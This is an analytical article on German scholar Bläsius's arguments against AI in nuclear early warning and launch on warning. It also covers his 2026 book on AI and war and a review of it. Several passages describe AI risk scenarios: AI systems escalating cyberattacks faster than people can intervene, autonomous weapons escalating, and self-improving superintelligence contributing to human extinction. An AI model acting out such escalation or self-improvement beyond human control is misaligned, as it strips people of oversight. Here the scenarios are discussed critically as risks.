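Darmstädter Signal's *Offene Briefe an SPD und Grüne* (2021) reproduces the two letters in which German partners of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons urged the Social Democrats and the Greens to bring Germany into the UN treaty banning nuclear weapons. They also wanted the American nuclear bombs removed from German soil. The letters make general demands for disarmament and do not mention false alarms.

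### Allies and appeals

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia invaded Ukraine, Bläsius published a short paper with two men from the security establishment. Michael Staack is a professor of international relations, and Reiner Schwalb is a retired brigadier general who had been German defence attaché in Moscow. Staack, Bläsius and Schwalb (2022), in *The Risk of Accidental Nuclear War and the War in Ukraine*, considered what a head of state would do if a false alarm came in during the war. A country that can still strike back after a first strike does not need to fire on a warning, and they thought most governments accepted this. But they gave four reasons why a leader might fire anyway:

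- A counterstrike is easier and more effective before the enemy's missiles land than after.
- A leader who already expects an attack is more likely to believe the alarm.
- The country may be in such danger that the leader is considering nuclear weapons in any case.
- The leader may want to order the retaliation personally, and might not survive long enough to do it later.

They also expected cyberattacks to spread the conflict. The victim usually cannot tell whether a government or a private hacker is responsible, and would probably blame the enemy state. They mainly recommended direct contact between the Russian and American military leaderships. They did not quantify the danger, so the absence of a nuclear exchange afterwards is only weak evidence about whether they were right.

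The three men also edited *Künstliche Intelligenz und nukleare Bedrohungen* (Bläsius, Schwalb and Staack, 2022), a short book on AI and nuclear threats. The contributors included the Green politician Katja Keul, who called for more public information and transparency, and the retired colonel Wolfgang Richter, who wrote on prevention. In December 2024 Bläsius contributed an article on accidental nuclear war to *Atomwaffen*, a magazine issue from the Informationsstelle Militarisierung (IMI), an antimilitarist organisation in Tübingen.

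A month later he signed *Offener Brief an alle Kandidierenden zur Bundestagswahl 2025* (2025), an open letter to all candidates in the German federal election. It opposed the plan to station American medium-range missiles in Germany from 2026. The signatories argued that these weapons could destroy Russian missile silos, command centres and early-warning systems within minutes. They argued that Russia would respond by aiming similar weapons at Germany, and that a single error could then start a nuclear war. Opponents of the Pershing II made the same argument in 1983. The new missiles were to carry conventional warheads, but Russian staff with only minutes to decide could not tell which type of warhead an approaching missile carried.

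Common Dreams also says that Bläsius founded a second website, ki-folgen.de ("consequences of AI"), and sits on the scientific advisory board of the Erhard Eppler Circle. According to Erhard-Eppler-Kreis' *September Newsletter* (2026), the Social Democrat Erhard Eppler founded the group because he feared a return to the political habits of the 19th century. In September 2026, Blog der Republik's *Zehn Thesen zur Künstlichen Intelligenz für das neue sozialdemokratische Grundsatzprogramm* (2026) presented the Circle's ten proposed theses on AI for the Social Democrats' new party programme. Axel Fersen, not Bläsius, wrote the Circle's articles that autumn on autonomous weapons and on AI in nuclear decisions.

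### Why AI cannot repair launch on warning

Bläsius and Siekmann set out their case in detail in their second article of 2021, on AI in military early warning. They begin with the quality of the data. Some rules hold without exception. For example, if x is a child of y and y is a child of z, then x is a grandchild of z. A program that applies this rule to true statements gets true results. Other rules are uncertain. A car's owner is normally the person using it, but a son or daughter may have borrowed it, or the owner may be a company.

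Knowledge can also be vague, as in "a heavy car needs a lot of fuel", where a program has to work with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. When knowledge is incomplete, the program assumes what is typical, for example that a bird can fly, until new information shows that the bird is an ostrich. AI researchers have developed methods for all these cases, but the conclusions remain uncertain too. A program can detect and correct a false assumption only once it runs into a contradiction.

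The data behind a missile alarm are uncertain, vague and incomplete. Unusual light from the sun or moon and flocks of birds on radar have caused errors. The brightness and size of a signal are matters of degree. Some signals never arrive, because newer missiles can steer around sensors and electronic jamming can hide an attack. Staff therefore cannot count on a second, independent source to check the first. Bläsius and Siekmann expected drones, satellites and burning space debris to make the data even harder to interpret.

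People therefore also consider the political situation. In quiet times they tend to assume a fault. In a crisis they look for causes, and an unrelated event at the same moment can make a false alarm seem real. A program without political information would lack the safeguard that people provide in quiet times, but adding that information would make it depend on even vaguer data. In 2018 the German armed forces started a project called Preview to predict crises and wars from trade figures, social media, intelligence reports and other sources. Bläsius and Siekmann knew of no link between Preview and missile warning, but they worried that officials assessing an alarm might consult such a system and be swayed by a forecast of war.

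Bläsius and Siekmann accept that only computers can classify flying objects and calculate their speed, height and direction fast enough. But a classification may depend on hundreds of features, and the program usually cannot give a reason that a person could follow. Even if it listed the features, nobody could check them in a few minutes. The staff can only believe the result, so requiring a human to take the final decision offers little protection. Fersen (2026) similarly argues in *Der Mensch am Schlüssel reicht nicht* ("The Human at the Key Is Not Enough") that the officers who turn the launch keys may be carrying out a genuine order based on a false picture of the situation. Slovic and Lin (2026) add in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI can overwhelm decision-makers with information during a crisis, which would worsen the shortage of time.

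Bläsius and Siekmann accept that machines may sometimes judge better than people. In January 2020, the United States killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani, and Iran attacked American positions in Iraq in return. Shortly afterwards, an Iranian air-defence crew mistook a Ukrainian airliner for a cruise missile and shot it down. The crew was expecting an American attack and probably gave the political context too much weight. Bläsius and Siekmann suggest that a machine might have done better, because the size of the radar signal presumably did not fit a cruise missile, and a computer might also have had time to check flight schedules.

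Their opposite example is the Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983. A satellite reported five approaching intercontinental missiles, and checks showed that it was working correctly. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, was under orders to pass the warning on. He instead judged it a false alarm, because he thought it unlikely that the Americans would attack with only five missiles and he did not want to be responsible for millions of deaths. Bläsius and Siekmann think a machine might have rated the attack as real.

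Petrov doubted the alarm because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. A programmer could have written this reasoning as a rule, which weakens Petrov's case as evidence against machines, but thinking of the rule beforehand is hard. Bläsius and Siekmann make the more general point that whoever chooses a program's features and priorities, or the data it learns from, cannot foresee how those choices will affect its response to a particular alarm. When people assess an alarm, the result depends on who is on duty and their state of mind.

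They conclude that neither people nor machines can decide without error in so short a time. Since humanity's survival must not depend on one such decision, they argue, launch on warning is unacceptable whoever decides, and AI cannot solve the problem. This conclusion rests mostly on a moral judgement about what may be risked. The points about data and time show that errors are unavoidable, but not that AI would make them more frequent. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, an article for an American arms-control organisation, Agahi (2026) writes that advances in AI could improve how early-warning systems process and verify information. Both views can be right, because even if AI halved the number of dangerous false alarms, Bläsius could still reject a policy under which a single remaining error might kill most of humanity.

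A government with missile submarines would lose little by giving up launch on warning, but one that keeps all its missiles in silos at known locations would lose a lot. Governments may also want automation for reasons other than accuracy. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. If so, some governments may want automation even if they accept everything Bläsius says about the danger.

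### Is it only a question of time?

Springer published *Künstliche Intelligenz und Krieg* on 24 February 2026. In it Bläsius makes the stronger claim that an event whose probability stays permanently above zero is certain to happen at some point. Marischka quotes this claim at the start of his review.

Suppose that the risk of accidental nuclear war is 1% in every year that begins without one having happened. The chance of getting through n years is then 0.99<sup>n</sup>, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The result changes if the yearly risk declines:

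| Yearly risk | Chance of war within 50 years | Within 100 years | In the long run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 1% | 39% | 63% | 100% |
| 1%, then 1/2%, 1/3%, 1/4% and so on | 4% | 5% | 100% |
| 1%, then halved every year | just under 2% | just under 2% | just under 2% |

Taken literally, the claim is false. If the yearly risk starts at 1% and halves every year, it never reaches zero, yet war will probably never happen, because 1% plus 0.5% plus 0.25% and so on never adds up to more than 2%. War becomes certain in the long run only if the yearly risks add up to infinity. Those in the second row do, but the chance of war would take about 10<sup>30</sup> years to reach one half. The claim holds if nuclear weapons exist indefinitely and the risk never falls below some fixed minimum, such as one in a thousand per year.

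Bläsius therefore needs evidence that the risk is not shrinking fast enough. In 2021 he and Siekmann expected the risk to rise sharply over the coming years and decades. More countries have nuclear weapons than in the 1980s, and they have early-warning systems or will build them. Climate change will make land and water scarcer, causing more political crises, in which a false alarm is more dangerous. Hypersonic missiles shorten the warning time, and weapons in space, cyberattacks and AI make the systems more complex. In the book he also cites the confrontation between the great powers and the rise in military spending.

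These are reasons to expect a higher risk, but they do not show how high it is. People who think the fear is overstated can cite the same false alarms. In June 1980, for example, staff at the command posts doubted the display almost from the start. Governments can also learn from such failures.

The absence of an accidental nuclear war so far is only weak evidence for either side. The United States began operating missile early-warning radars around 1960. If the risk had been a constant 1% a year since then, the chance of 65 years without such a war would have been 52%. At 5% a year, it would have been about 4%. The record is evidence against a risk as high as 5%, but it does not show whether the risk is 1% or 0.1%.

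Governments can also lower the risk themselves. bidt's *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence*, which presents the same argument as the 2021 article, calls for better communication between nuclear powers, fewer weapons, a lower state of alert, more exchange of early-warning information, and no automatic decisions on nuclear use. Cutting a yearly risk from 1% to 0.1% would reduce the chance of war within a century from 63% to about 10%, although war would still be certain eventually if the risk then stayed constant.

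### From false alarms to superintelligence

The book covers much more than early warning. Bläsius writes that AI systems could replace human hackers in finding security flaws, choosing targets and timing attacks. Marischka notes that a few weeks after publication, it became known that the American company Anthropic had developed Mythos, a model that finds such flaws very quickly.

Bläsius's larger fear is a "flash war" on the internet, in which one AI system carries out a cyberattack, other systems detect and imitate it, and the attacks escalate faster than people can intervene. He concedes that current systems may not yet be technically capable of this. He also points out that an attacker can repeat the same cyberattack as often as it works, whereas an army eventually uses up its missiles. Individuals and private groups, as well as states, could start such a chain reaction.

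He sees the same danger of escalation between autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. He does not reject the technology outright, and thinks such weapons could become more accurate and cause less collateral damage. He has high hopes for self-driving cars. He also describes Perimeter, a Soviet system of the 1980s that could allegedly launch a massive nuclear retaliation without human control. In 2023, American politicians introduced a bill to deny federal money to systems of this kind. Bläsius doubts that political will could prevent them permanently.

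He applies the vocabulary of the 2021 article to superintelligence, meaning AI far superior to humans. Forecasts of it are vague because they give only rough periods and leave open how fully a system would meet the definition, and uncertain because nobody can state their probability precisely. He concludes that superintelligence is "not impossible" and that it might contribute to human extinction. Every step towards it brings large advantages, so nobody has an obvious reason to stop, and a system that reached a certain level might improve itself rapidly. The reasoning about probabilities above zero is weaker here than for nuclear war, because there is no history of near misses from which to estimate a minimum risk.

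Marischka's June 2026 review is largely favourable. He credits Bläsius with reviving an awareness, common in the 1980s and since suppressed, that a nuclear war could start at any time. He praises the sober account of how conflicts escalate, the accessible introduction to older forms of AI, and an often "almost mathematical" clarity. He accepts the claim about permanent probabilities as compelling without testing it. IMI, which published the review, had also published Bläsius's 2024 article, so this was a friendly venue.

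Marischka also has substantial criticisms. He finds that the book sometimes seems stuck in the 1980s. It barely touches on AI's energy use and the power of the companies that build it, and Bläsius quotes mostly older men of high military or scientific rank. Marischka also complains of repetition and "adventurous" comma placement, for which he blames the publisher's editing. The textbook part stops abruptly at neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. Bläsius declines to explain them and refers readers to the internet, with footnotes to Wikipedia. Marischka thinks this was probably the right decision, but the warnings about cyberwar and superintelligence concern exactly the systems that the book does not explain, so readers have to take Bläsius's view of what those systems can do largely on trust.

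### Rules that nobody can check

Bläsius is pessimistic about arms control for military AI. Inspectors can count missiles and silos, but software can be copied any number of times and sent abroad in encrypted form. A system that keeps learning also changes after an inspection. Private companies do much of the development, and he thinks states can hardly control them or stop their exports. Marischka infers that military AI may be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, which governments could at least dismantle.

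Governments are nevertheless discussing limits. In September 2026 the 128 parties to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons agreed on a non-binding text about autonomous weapons. According to Fersen's *Deutschland lässt sich die Tür bei letalen autonomen Waffensystemen offen* (2026), the United States and Russia pushed for softer wording into the final night. The text could lead to treaty negotiations, at the earliest at the convention's review conference in November.

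A treaty would not in itself answer Bläsius's objection that nobody could verify compliance. But rules can have some effect without inspections. The convention banning biological weapons has no inspection system, and most countries appear to respect it, although the Soviet Union secretly broke it on a large scale. A rule on autonomous weapons could likewise guide armies that intend to follow the law, but it would do little against a government that wants to cheat. It would not cover early-warning computers, since the talks concern conventional weapons.
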